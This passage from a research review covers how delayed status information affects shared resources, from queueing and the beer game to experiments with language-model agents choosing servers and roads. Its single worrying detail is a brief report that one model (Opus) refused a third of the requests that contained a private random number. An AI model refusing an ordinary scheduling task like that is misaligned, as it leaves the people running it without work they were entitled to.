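A report can also help users estimate a resource's current state from old information. In *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019), customers learn a weighted sum of the queue's length and how fast it is changing. If a queue had 20 people five minutes ago and was growing by two a minute, it probably has about 30 now. The paper proves that there is a best weight, which allows the longest delay before the queue lengths begin to oscillate.

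Mitzenmacher tested another correction, in which each job is added to the posted load of its server when it is assigned. Completed jobs stay on the list until the next update, but the list shows where earlier jobs went, so later ones can be sent elsewhere. When updates were rare, this did better than comparing two random servers. TranSend's engineers used essentially the same method to stop its load swings. The method requires every job to use one shared list. An organization can set that up for its own agents, but it can't add the jobs of a public service's other customers.

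## How people and language models misjudge delayed effects

Mitzenmacher's shared list of assigned jobs worked because it counted jobs whose effects hadn't yet appeared in the load reports. Anyone who knows how long a delay is can keep a similar count of their own actions. In experiments, people and language models often fail to do this, even when told about the delay.

### Overuse without rivals

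In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes gave each of 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing sector, a simulated fishery of their own and let them decide how many ships to build. On average, they built about 60% too many. Competition can't explain the excess, because nobody else could take the fish they left behind.

Delay better explains why owners build too many ships. A new ship brings in good catches while fish are plentiful, and the stock falls only later, when the ship still has years of use left. If owners keep building until catches drop, they end up with more ships than the stock can support.

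In a later experiment, reported in *Misperceptions of Basic Dynamics* (2004), Moxnes put people in charge of a reindeer pasture that was already overgrazed. Again each person was the only manager. Most cut the herd too little and too slowly, and the lichen that the reindeer eat kept shrinking.

An invented example shows why a cautious cut can fail. Suppose the lichen grows logistically, with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 100$. It grows fastest at 50 units, adding 10 units a year, but at 20 units it adds only 6.4. If the lichen is at 20 units and the manager cuts a herd that eats 10 units a year by a fifth, the reindeer still eat 8. The lichen then loses 1.6 units in the first year and more in the next. The manager has to cut the herd by more than 36% for the lichen to recover, although a recovered pasture could feed the original herd.

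Some of the overuse in a commons may therefore be a mistake that each user would also make alone. Piatti and colleagues similarly found single language models choosing unsustainable harvests with no group to compete against. But Moxnes didn't test the same fishery with rivals, so his results don't show how much of the overuse in a real commons comes from misjudgment.

### Orders already on the way

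The best-known experiment on delay is the beer game, a classroom exercise from around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, except that the factory decides how much to brew. Holding stock costs money, and so does owing beer to a customer. Only the retailer sees how much the public buys, and the players can't talk to each other. Orders take time to travel up the chain, and shipments typically take another two weeks to come down.

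Orders usually vary more at each step up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. In the standard version, the public buys four units a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. That single change is enough to produce large waves of orders at the factory.

John Sterman, in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), explained the waves by what he called misperceptions of feedback: people give too little weight to the delay between an action and its effect. He described each player's order $O$ with a rule of this form:

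$$O = \max\bigl(0,\; \hat D + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta L)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat D$ is expected demand, $S$ is the stock on hand, $L$ is the amount on order and $S'$ is the player's target. $\alpha$ is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and $\beta$ is the share of the units on order that the player counts as if they had arrived. Sterman's estimates of $\beta$ averaged about 0.34, and the teams' costs were about ten times the lowest possible.

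This example shows the effect of ignoring $L$. A shop normally sells 4 crates a week, wants 12 in stock and waits three weeks for deliveries. One week it receives its usual 4 crates but sells 10, so its stock falls from 12 to 6.

| Week | Stock, ignoring orders on the way | New order | Stock, counting them | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
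| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The careless shop orders the six missing crates three times because its shelf looks equally empty in each of the first three weeks. Its stock rises to 24 crates and then falls to 4, although customers bought six extra crates only once. Its supplier sees three large orders followed by none, and could easily mistake this for a boom and collapse in demand.

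The client in Isaacs and colleagues' server simulation made a comparable mistake when it resent requests that were still in the queue.

### Harm that arrives later

In the beer game, a player who forgets the delay mainly suffers from stock that arrives too late or all at once. When several people share a resource, delay can also hide the harm they do to one another. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024) tested this in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?* with a "public bad", an activity that benefits the person who does it and harms everyone in the group.

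Groups of four played for 20 rounds, and each person could use up to 15 points per round. Each point earned its user 9 cents and eventually cost every member of the group, including the user, 3 cents. Each person therefore profited from using all 15 points, but if all four did so, each gained 135 cents a round and eventually lost 180.

The researchers varied only how fast the harm arrived. If $C(t)$ is the group's total use in round $t$, each member lost

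$$h(t) = \mu\left(C(t) + \delta\,C(t-1) + \delta^2 C(t-2) + \dots\right)$$

With fast harm, $\delta$ was 0.1 and $\mu$ was 2.7, so most of the loss came immediately. With slow harm, $\delta$ was 0.9 and $\mu$ was 0.3. The total loss per point, $\mu/(1-\delta)$, was 3 cents in both versions, and a deduction at the end covered any harm still to come. Before the game began, everyone read these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly.

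Average use didn't differ significantly between the two versions, but it rose faster when harm was slow, by about 0.30 points per round compared with 0.24. This difference in trend was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in one that allowed the trends to curve.

Egberts and colleagues attribute the faster rise to people not having experienced harm yet, rather than failing to anticipate it. If everybody used all their points, each person lost 27 cents in the first round when harm was fast, but every round stayed profitable until the fourteenth when harm was slow. After a person's first losing round, their use fell by about two points and stayed significantly lower for four rounds. The time people took to answer the questions about the rules, a rough measure of comprehension, didn't predict how much they used in groups.

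This explanation is plausible, but the statistics support it less firmly than the researchers suggest. They point out that the difference in average use between fast and slow harm is not statistically significant once they account for first losses, but it wasn't significant before that either, and it barely changed, from 1.22 points to 1.17. The significant difference was in the trend, which that analysis leaves out. First losses also tend to follow rounds of heavy use, so part of the drop in use afterwards may be a return to normal.

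Another part of the experiment suggests that failing to anticipate harm also matters. Sixty people played alone with three computer players that copied whatever the person had done in the previous round. The best plan was to use nothing until the last round, then use everything. Only 10 of the 30 people facing fast harm and 5 of the 30 facing slow harm followed this plan exactly. Use again rose faster with slow harm, and the difference was larger than in the groups. These people had no reason to distrust anyone, and their use didn't show the same drop after a first loss.

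Other evidence on delayed harm is mixed. In one climate experiment that Egberts and colleagues describe, a two-round delay did not affect cooperation overall, though harmful use rose over time when damage was delayed. In another, people began more cautiously when the damage was permanent.

### Language models run the supply chain

Several studies have tested language models in the beer game, including *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, which repeats several experiments on people besides the auction described earlier.

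| Study | Models | Delay | What an agent normally sees | What sharing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-72B | Fixed shipping time | Its own position and its past orders | Information about its partners |
| *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* | Eleven GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, none built for extended reasoning | Lags for orders and deliveries | Its own position | Stock along the whole chain |
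| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1; DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 for deeper reasoning | Two rounds, or three for the factory | Its own stock, unfilled orders, demand and arriving deliveries | Stock and unfilled orders at every stage |
| Long and colleagues | Several, including GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3 4B | Usually two weeks for a shipment | Its own stock, unfilled orders and incoming shipments | Customer demand or, in other tests, stock or orders on the way |

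Language models also produce the bullwhip effect. Zhao and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of demand at one stage by that at the stage below, so a ratio above 1 means the swings grew. All five models they tested amplified the swings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite amplified them most, with ratios of 19.22 and 28.61.

Jiang and colleagues used an easier setting, in which customers bought a random amount from a fixed range of 0 to 8 every round. Across 32 runs per group, order variance still rose by 74% to 82%. They then adapted Sterman's test to estimate how strongly each agent's orders responded to stock on hand and to units on order. A player who fully accounts for units on order should respond equally to both. In every condition, the models gave too little weight to units on order.

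This neglect was avoidable. A simple rule that subtracted incoming shipments before ordering more produced no significant bullwhip effect in the same simulation, and it doesn't require any information about the other businesses' stock.

### Whether sharing information helps

The four studies disagree about the effects of shared information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, it reduced order variance for all four single-model groups. The median variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1 for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 23.1 to 20.7 for GPT-4.1. Sharing made the swings smaller, but agents still neglected orders already on the way, which is the mistake Sterman identified.

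Agents with shared information were also prompted to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were prompted to rely on their own local state. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the different goal rather than the shared information. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same goal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that sharing reduced the swings. Qwen-2.5-72B's ratios fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, which the researchers attribute to the model copying its partners. But copying a partner's orders exactly would produce a ratio of 1. A ratio near zero means that upstream demand hardly varied, which could also happen if agents kept ordering the same amount whatever customers needed.

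In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the human finding that sharing stock levels reduces order swings. The study counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.01, a standard the original experiment with people would also have failed, so this is not strong evidence against sharing. Jiang and colleagues give p-values of 0.028 for the original experiment and 0.048 and 0.221 for two later repetitions with people. The more useful finding is that agents near the factory could destabilize the chain even when those near the customer responded sensibly to the shared figures.

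The kind of information also matters. Long and colleagues found that telling every agent the current customer demand cut total costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility further helped GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Sharing stock levels or orders on the way helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

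A likely reason is that players can use current customer demand directly, and would otherwise have to infer it from distorted orders. Another business's stock level is harder to use because low stock at the wholesaler could mean that demand is high or that a large delivery is due tomorrow.

### Whether more reasoning helps

More reasoning usually made the supply chain cheaper to run. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, without shared information, a chain of DeepSeek-R1 agents cost 35% less than a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, and GPT-5 cost 12% less than GPT-4.1. But variance grew by almost the same amount for both models in each pair, and the reasoning models still gave too little weight to orders that had been placed but had not yet arrived.

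When the researchers put a reasoning model in one of the three upstream positions and left simpler models in the others, that model's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. They suggest that better reasoning about misleading local information leads to stronger reactions. This pattern disappeared when the agents had shared information.

In Long and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The small reasoning model Qwen-3 4B did even better, so size alone doesn't explain the gains. DeepSeek-R1 had done well in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but in Long and colleagues' tests a version of it broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. A model's success in one version of the game is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in another.

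Long and colleagues also measured reliability by running each set-up 30 times with the same customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The last column is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 77% below the student teams' average, and GPT-5 mini's was 33% below, but a company that used GPT-5 mini could have an average cost one time and more than double that the next. Qwen-3 4B's orders at the same point in the game varied more between runs at each step up the chain, and usually more as the game went on. Small differences in early orders changed the stock and shipments that agents saw later, which led to larger differences in their later orders.

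These swings appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so they came from the agents' own decisions. Asking Qwen-3 4B for 100 answers and using the most common one didn't make its orders more reliable. The researchers conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy, and that majority voting can't correct an error most of the answers share.

Training Qwen-3 4B on the game with simulated demand helped much more, reducing its average cost to 952 and the variation between runs to 13%. All four positions used one shared model, trained on results from across the chain. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

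A spending limit also cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by about 22% and its highest cost by 45%, without any training. But the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. As with the coin in Johnson's resource game, the rule looks simple to the agent, but someone used hidden information to set it.

### A famous game without a commons

The beer game has been in textbooks for decades, so language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of it. A model might do well because it learned from them that players should count orders on the way. Or it might copy the panicking players in the textbooks, which would make a human-like bias look like a reasoning error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate strategic reasoning from the effects of training data.

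If the models did recall the lesson, their failures are more informative than their successes, because they still made the mistake it describes. Qwen-3 4B's improvement after practice fits this reading, since explaining a delay and managing one are different skills. Researchers could test whether the models rely on recall by disguising the game, for example as a hospital ordering blood, and changing the delays so that no remembered strategy fits.

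Even a perfect test of the beer game would reveal little about restraint, because the supply chain has delays and hidden states but no shared stock. A wholesaler that orders too much pays to store the excess and misleads its supplier, but it doesn't leave less beer for other wholesalers, because the game has only one. All four businesses also do better if they count their own orders correctly, without anyone having to give something up.

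The missing information also differs. A beer-game player can always work out what it has on order from its own past orders and deliveries, but a fisher with a late report also needs to know what the others caught. Even an agent that handles its own orders perfectly could therefore fail in the fishery, and one that neglects them will probably do no better at accounting for other users' hidden catches.

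Agents that misjudge a delay can also look selfish, which may have happened with the energy reserve in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study. Putting a single model in charge of the whole reserve, the way Moxnes set up his fishery, would help to tell misjudgment from selfishness. If that model still ran the reserve down, rivalry couldn't be the cause.

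## Language-model agents sharing servers with late status reports

Agents that share servers compete for capacity, unlike the businesses in the beer game, which each have their own supplier. An agent can therefore interpret an old report correctly and still have its request refused because other agents reached the same conclusion. The two-server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is the most direct test of this problem so far. It separately measures whether agents discover that a failed server has recovered, act on evidence of the recovery, and spread their jobs across both servers.

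Each of the 16 agents has one job and four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. In each round, an agent can choose server A, choose server B or wait. Server A is down until round 2, after which it can complete six jobs per round, while server B can complete two jobs in every round. If a server gets too many requests, a lottery decides which ones it accepts. Agents can't communicate, and their instructions are to complete their own jobs.

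The shared status report is two rounds old, so it wrongly shows A working in rounds 0 and 1 and down in rounds 2 and 3. The servers could complete up to 20 jobs in the four rounds, which is more than enough, but B alone can complete only eight.

The main tests used GPT-6 Luna without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 with low reasoning effort. Later tests added GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

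### Moving together when nothing is broken

The researchers also ran a version with no failure, in which A could complete six jobs in every round. In 12 of the groups, Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received, completed and refused in the previous round, and all 12 groups did exactly the same thing.

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Unused places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
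| 0 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The last two jobs finished in round 3. Agents whose requests A had refused could see that B had been idle, so all ten went there and left A empty. This synchronization slowed the work. Jobs took an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.83 in groups that didn't see the counts. In those groups, refused agents mostly tried A again, which wasted B but kept the larger server busy. Using both servers fully from the start would have cut the average to 0.5.

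The same counts were very useful when A had failed and recovered. With basic instructions and one version of the status report, Haiku groups that saw the counts missed 20% of deadlines, while groups that didn't missed 74%. In nine of the 12 groups with counts, an agent got a job through A in round 2, and the others could see this in the counts before the last round. In the groups without counts, no agent tried A after it recovered. The habit of leaving a crowded server may even have helped here, because B was crowded.

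### Trying a server that the report lists as down

Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first two rounds to study discovery separately, sending every agent to B, which completed four jobs. The remaining 12 agents then chose freely in round 2, when A was working again but the report still listed its capacity as zero. They didn't see the request counts.

With the basic instructions, or with an added reminder of the rules, agents chose A in none of 1,152 choices. The basic instructions already explained that capacity could change and that reports might describe an earlier round. B had only two places for 12 agents, and the agents could see that 12 of them were left. An agent that expected the others to stay at B had a one in six chance of success there, so trying A made sense if the chance that A had recovered was higher than that.

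Other groups read a 69-word description of how A's capacity could change. It explained that A might start at zero, could recover once to six, and would then stay up. It didn't give the time of recovery or suggest trying A. The description's effect depended heavily on the layout of the status report.

| Model | Report layout | Chose A without the description | Chose A with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Compact | 0% | 0.7% |
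| Luna | Expanded | 0% | 58.3% |
| Haiku | Compact | 0% | 1.4% |
| Haiku | Expanded | 0% | 99.3% |

Both layouts gave the same capacities. The compact layout had one observation time for the whole report, while the expanded layout gave each server its own time, labelled the figures as delayed, repeated them, and included an empty list of confirmations. In a later test, separate times with matching instructions were enough to raise the share choosing A from 0% to 92% for Luna and from 5% to 76% for Haiku. An observation time next to the zero may help a model treat the zero as outdated, but the experiment can't show how the models used the time.

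The description also helped in full runs, where agents made all their own choices. Given the compact report and visible request counts, Luna missed 61% of deadlines with the basic instructions, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the description.

In runs where A never recovered, agents given the description missed about as many deadlines as agents without it, or somewhat fewer. Without request counts, for example, Luna's rate of missed deadlines fell from 67% to 56%, where 50% was the lowest possible. This is probably because the description also warned agents not to assume that A was up at the start. However, a wasted request used up only one of an agent's rounds, and the simulated server couldn't fail again. A real server that has just restarted might fail again if a dozen agents check on it at once.

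Even in the simulation, too many agents sometimes chose A. With the description and the expanded report, almost all of Haiku's agents went to A, so B was usually idle, and the group completed an average of 6.1 of a possible eight jobs in that round. Luna's agents split more evenly between A and B and completed an average of 7.5.

### One success, shared with everyone

Sometimes one agent finds a working server and the others only have to believe that it works. To test this situation, the program sent one agent to A in round 2 and the other 11 to B. The servers completed three jobs, leaving nine agents with unfinished jobs and one round to go. Some groups then saw a record showing that A had completed a request in round 2, while the status report still showed zero for round 1.

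Among agents that had read the recovery description, the record raised the share choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku, averaged over the two layouts. Missed deadlines fell from 34% to 14% for Luna and from 30% to 19% for Haiku. The lowest possible rate of missed deadlines was 6%, because nine agents competed for eight places.

Seeing the record wasn't always enough to make agents choose A. With the basic instructions and the compact report, only 1% of Haiku agents chose A after seeing it. When the researchers added the reminder that a reported capacity belongs to the time of observation, all of them chose A. Before anyone had succeeded at A, the same reminder led no agents to try it, so a group can be good at using a discovery without ever making one.

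Ezaki and colleagues also shortened the delay to one round. The ordinary report then showed A's recovery by the last round, and most agents chose A without needing the record. The record's effect on the share choosing A was 46 percentage points smaller for Luna and 71 percentage points smaller for Haiku than with the longer delay.

Agents with fresher reports could see that A was working, but they still crowded onto it. When reports were one round late, every Haiku agent chose A, whether or not it had the record, so each group completed six jobs and left B's two places empty.

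### Nine agents and eight places

When $m$ of the nine agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of jobs completed is

$$C(m) = \min(m, 6) + \min(9 - m, 2)$$

This is eight if six or seven agents choose A, and six if all nine do. A scheduler could easily reach eight by assigning each agent to a server. But the nine agents act separately and read identical text, so the model gives each of them the same probability $p$ of choosing A. If they choose independently, the group can expect to complete

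$$E[C] = \sum_{m=0}^{9} \binom{9}{m} p^m (1-p)^{9-m}\, C(m)$$

The best $p$ depends on how one agent's choice affects the number of jobs completed when $k$ of the other eight agents choose A. If $k$ is five or less, A has a spare place, so the group completes one more job if this agent chooses A. If $k$ is seven or eight, B has a spare place, so choosing B adds a job. If $k$ is six, either choice gives the same total. The expected total is therefore highest when $k \le 5$ and $k \ge 7$ are equally likely, which happens at $p \approx 0.741$. The table shows the possible results at that probability.

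| Agents choosing A | Probability | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7% | 6 |
| 8 | 21% | 7 |
| 7 | 30% | 8 |
| 6 | 24% | 8 |
| 5 | 13% | 7 |
| 4 | 4% | 6 |
| 3 or fewer | 1% | 5 or fewer |

The average is 7.40 jobs. No group of identical agents choosing independently can do better on average, however well each of them reasons.

Selfishness alone would do very little harm here. If the agents knew both capacities and how many agents were left, then in the equilibrium where they all use the same probability, each would choose A 81% of the time, for an average of 7.29 jobs. When all nine choose A, each has a six in nine chance of success, while an agent that switched to B alone would be certain to succeed. So well-informed selfish agents wouldn't settle on the crowding seen at A.

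Ezaki and colleagues repeated this last round with five models, running 24 groups per condition. All the agents had the recovery description and the expanded report. In the last column, each agent also received a different private random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using it.

| Model | Chose A after seeing the record | Jobs completed without the record | With the record | With the record and a private number |
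|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 99.5% | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Haiku | 100% | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Sol | 100% | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Opus | 98% | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini | 32% | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

The record clearly helped only Sol, whose agents almost all stayed at B without it. About half of Luna's and Haiku's agents already chose A without the record, and that split used the servers roughly as well as a unanimous choice did. Those shares vary even when the prompt is identical. Across four runs of the same test without the record, Luna's share choosing A ranged from 27% to 52%, so the benefit of sharing the record depends partly on when someone measures it.

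Gemini's agents were the exception. They didn't act unanimously, but after seeing the record they sent 68% of their requests to B, the smaller server, or about six requests per group for two places. Sharing the record seems to have pushed them further toward B, though the fall in completed jobs wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They might have been avoiding a crowd they expected at A, but their replies in an earlier test contained only the chosen action, so the reason is unknown.

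Since agents couldn't see one another's choices in that round, they can't have copied each other. The researchers estimated each model's probabilities of choosing A, B or waiting from 11 groups and used these probabilities to predict the twelfth. The predictions closely matched the average number of completed jobs. Separate copies of one model reading the same text were enough to produce the crowding.

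### Rival counts, rules and private numbers

In tests by Ezaki and colleagues, telling agents how many others were competing did not reliably reduce crowding on A. Every Haiku agent still chose A. The share of Luna agents choosing A rose from 71% to 92% with the compact report layout and fell from 100% to 80% with the expanded one, so the average effect was about zero. An agent that knows the count can work out that A will be overcrowded if everyone goes there, but it has no reason to be the one that leaves.

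The researchers tested an assignment rule that gave each agent a private random number and instructed those with numbers below 0.22 to choose B. When the rule left the others free to choose, Haiku's groups improved from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the free agents also chose B. In a later test that also showed the number of rivals, the same partial rule raised Luna's average from 7.12 to 7.67.

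A complete rule, which also sent everyone else to A, worked more predictably. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, and Luna completed 7.42. They couldn't reach eight every time because how many agents have low numbers varies by chance. The rule, like the coin in Johnson's resource game, depends on information the agents lack. Its threshold of 0.22 is roughly 2/9, which is B's capacity divided by the number of waiting jobs, so whoever writes the rule has to know both figures.

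Sol and Gemini improved even without a rule. Sol's agents seem to have used the private number to choose a server. In one test, none of the 150 agents with numbers below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with higher numbers did. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the number, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained it.

Giving agents numbers could help because the numbers differ, or simply because the prompt contains a number. To find out which, the researchers compared groups of nine agents that all had the same number with groups whose nine agents each had a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers, and each number appeared equally often in both.

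| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Haiku | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The figures are jobs completed in the last round. Sol chose A about 73% of the time in both conditions with numbers, close to the ideal rate, but the jobs completed differed greatly between them. When a whole group had the same number, its members tended to make the same choice. In seventeen groups, every agent chose A, and each group completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent most requests to B and completed two to four jobs each. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would have seen no difference between the conditions.

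Private numbers are therefore a remedy that is easy to provide, but a developer has to check that a particular model uses them. The researchers also suggest, but haven't tested, a coordinator that assigns jobs one by one and subtracts each from the remaining capacity, much like the shared list in Mitzenmacher's simulations.

### When crowding costs nothing

Unanimity isn't always wasteful. Suppose $n$ jobs are waiting, $h$ rounds remain, and the servers can complete $a$ and $b$ jobs per round. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs that needlessly miss the deadline is

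$$G = \min\{n,\, h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\, ha\}$$

With nine jobs and one round left, $G$ is $8 - 6 = 2$. With two rounds left, $G$ is zero, because A alone can complete up to 12 jobs in time. It is also zero if only six jobs are waiting. Haiku's groups matched these predictions exactly. With two rounds left, crowding only delayed some jobs. Haiku's groups that had seen the record completed six jobs in the first round, compared with 7.33 for groups that hadn't, and both finished all nine by the deadline.

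A true report of success can reduce the number of jobs completed if the server it favors is smaller. When server A recovered to a capacity of only three, Luna's groups completed an average of 4.71 out of five possible jobs without the record. When agents had the record, 91% of them chose A and the average fell to 3.75.

All these losses come from capacity that nobody uses in time, and each round starts afresh. In a recovering fishery, by contrast, nine boats that rushed in on good news could empty the stock again, while boats that stayed away because of an old report would give the fish time to breed. The experiment therefore can't show whether late reports make agents overuse a stock, or whether agents would trust a report of success as quickly if a rush could ruin the resource.

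### Agents that derive chance from shared labels

The same three researchers have also studied how shared information aligns agents in other settings. All of this work is in preprints, and another group would need to replicate it before anyone relied on the exact figures.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four agents that each had to decide whether to take part in something. The group's goal was for one third of its members to take part. If a fraction $f$ did, the group's loss was $(f - 1/3)^2$. Four agents that each took part independently with probability 1/3 would have an expected loss of

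$$\frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23}{4} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.056$$

Each agent's prompt included an identifier, a random string like those software uses to label agents and records. When every agent had its own identifier, groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses close to 0.056 or slightly below. When all four agents in a group shared one, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. The average rate of taking part hardly changed. The shared identifier made the four agents act almost as one, since a group that always acts as one and takes part a third of the time has an expected loss of $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^2 + \tfrac23(\tfrac13)^2 \approx 0.22$.

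The models appeared to treat the identifier as a random draw. Their choices mostly fit a rule of reading it as a large number, dividing it by the largest possible value, and taking part if the result was below the target. The choices alone don't show how the models made them.

Even distinct identifiers can cause problems under such a rule. One common type begins with its creation time, so those made in September 2026 all equal about 1/157 of the maximum, well below 1/3. With these identifiers, over 90% of both models' agents took part, and losses were even higher than with a shared identifier.

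Telling the agents to choose randomly didn't solve the problem. The researchers added a sentence requiring each agent to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. When each prompt instead contained its own random number, all three models tested took part exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers.

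Agents that share servers and work on the same task may see the same record number. If each uses that number to pick a "random" server or waiting time, they could all pick the same one. Ordinary code can generate random numbers more reliably, as programs already do when they add jitter to retries.

### A warning sent to every driver

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that warning agents about one another can make crowding worse. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road used by $n$ of $N$ drivers takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so an equal split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Agents remembered their own last five trips and, in most conditions, read a daily message.

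| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | Many switched together, but fewer than without a message |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly balanced |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

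With the warning, the agents kept avoiding the nearly empty road, apparently because they expected everyone else to go there. When 47 drivers take one road and three take the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would need only 26. Hardly any switched, even after the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

Adding accurate figures to the message didn't reliably shorten trips. The average trip fell from 95 to 86 minutes when the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the warning, but rose from 64 to 80 minutes when they added the same figures to the tip without a warning.

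Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes whether they read the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually took the road that had been less crowded and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the game. The agents were far more alike, and 98 of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time when it came with the warning. Differences between people probably helped to keep the roads balanced, though the experiment didn't test this directly. The people also earned bonuses for short trips and played at a different time from the agents, so the comparison isn't exact.

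In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

| Group of 20, all reading the warning | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

The average delay for the last group was 71 minutes, far shorter than for agents alone, but the agents bore almost all of it. If agents like these booked server time for customers, the customers would be worse off than people who booked it themselves.

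Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone read only the travel times, 65 when five agents read the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. As with the private numbers, giving agents different information helped separate them.

The warning's effect varied between models, adding only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded one road even when it read the tip without the warning, and its trips took 92 minutes. All the prompts asked agents to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged such second-guessing.

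### The same state in different words

The layout of the status report affected whether agents tried server A. In an earlier experiment, the way a shared state was described also determined whether a group of agents synchronized. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents stood at points on a circle and repeatedly chose to move forward, stay or move back after reading where the others were. The instructions did not tell them to line up.

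Some agents read a six-number summary, while others read a histogram showing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. With the summary, groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents lined up in all 12 runs where choosing to move forward actually moved an agent forward, but they never lined up with histograms. When each move was large, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups lined up in every run with histograms and in none with the summary.

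The summary leaves out details that the histogram contains, so the difference could come from the information or from its presentation. Presentation matters at least for single choices, since GPT-5.4 mini's choices changed when it read the same six numbers as text, in a table or with irrelevant text added. The researchers didn't test whether presentation alone can make a whole group line up. These agents also had no goal and no resource to share, so lining up didn't harm them.

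The reversal between models makes it hard to recommend a format. A status page that keeps one company's agents apart might bring another's together.

### The informational Braess paradox

In Braess's paradox, adding a road to a network makes every trip take longer. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked whether the same can happen when some drivers learn about a road that already exists.

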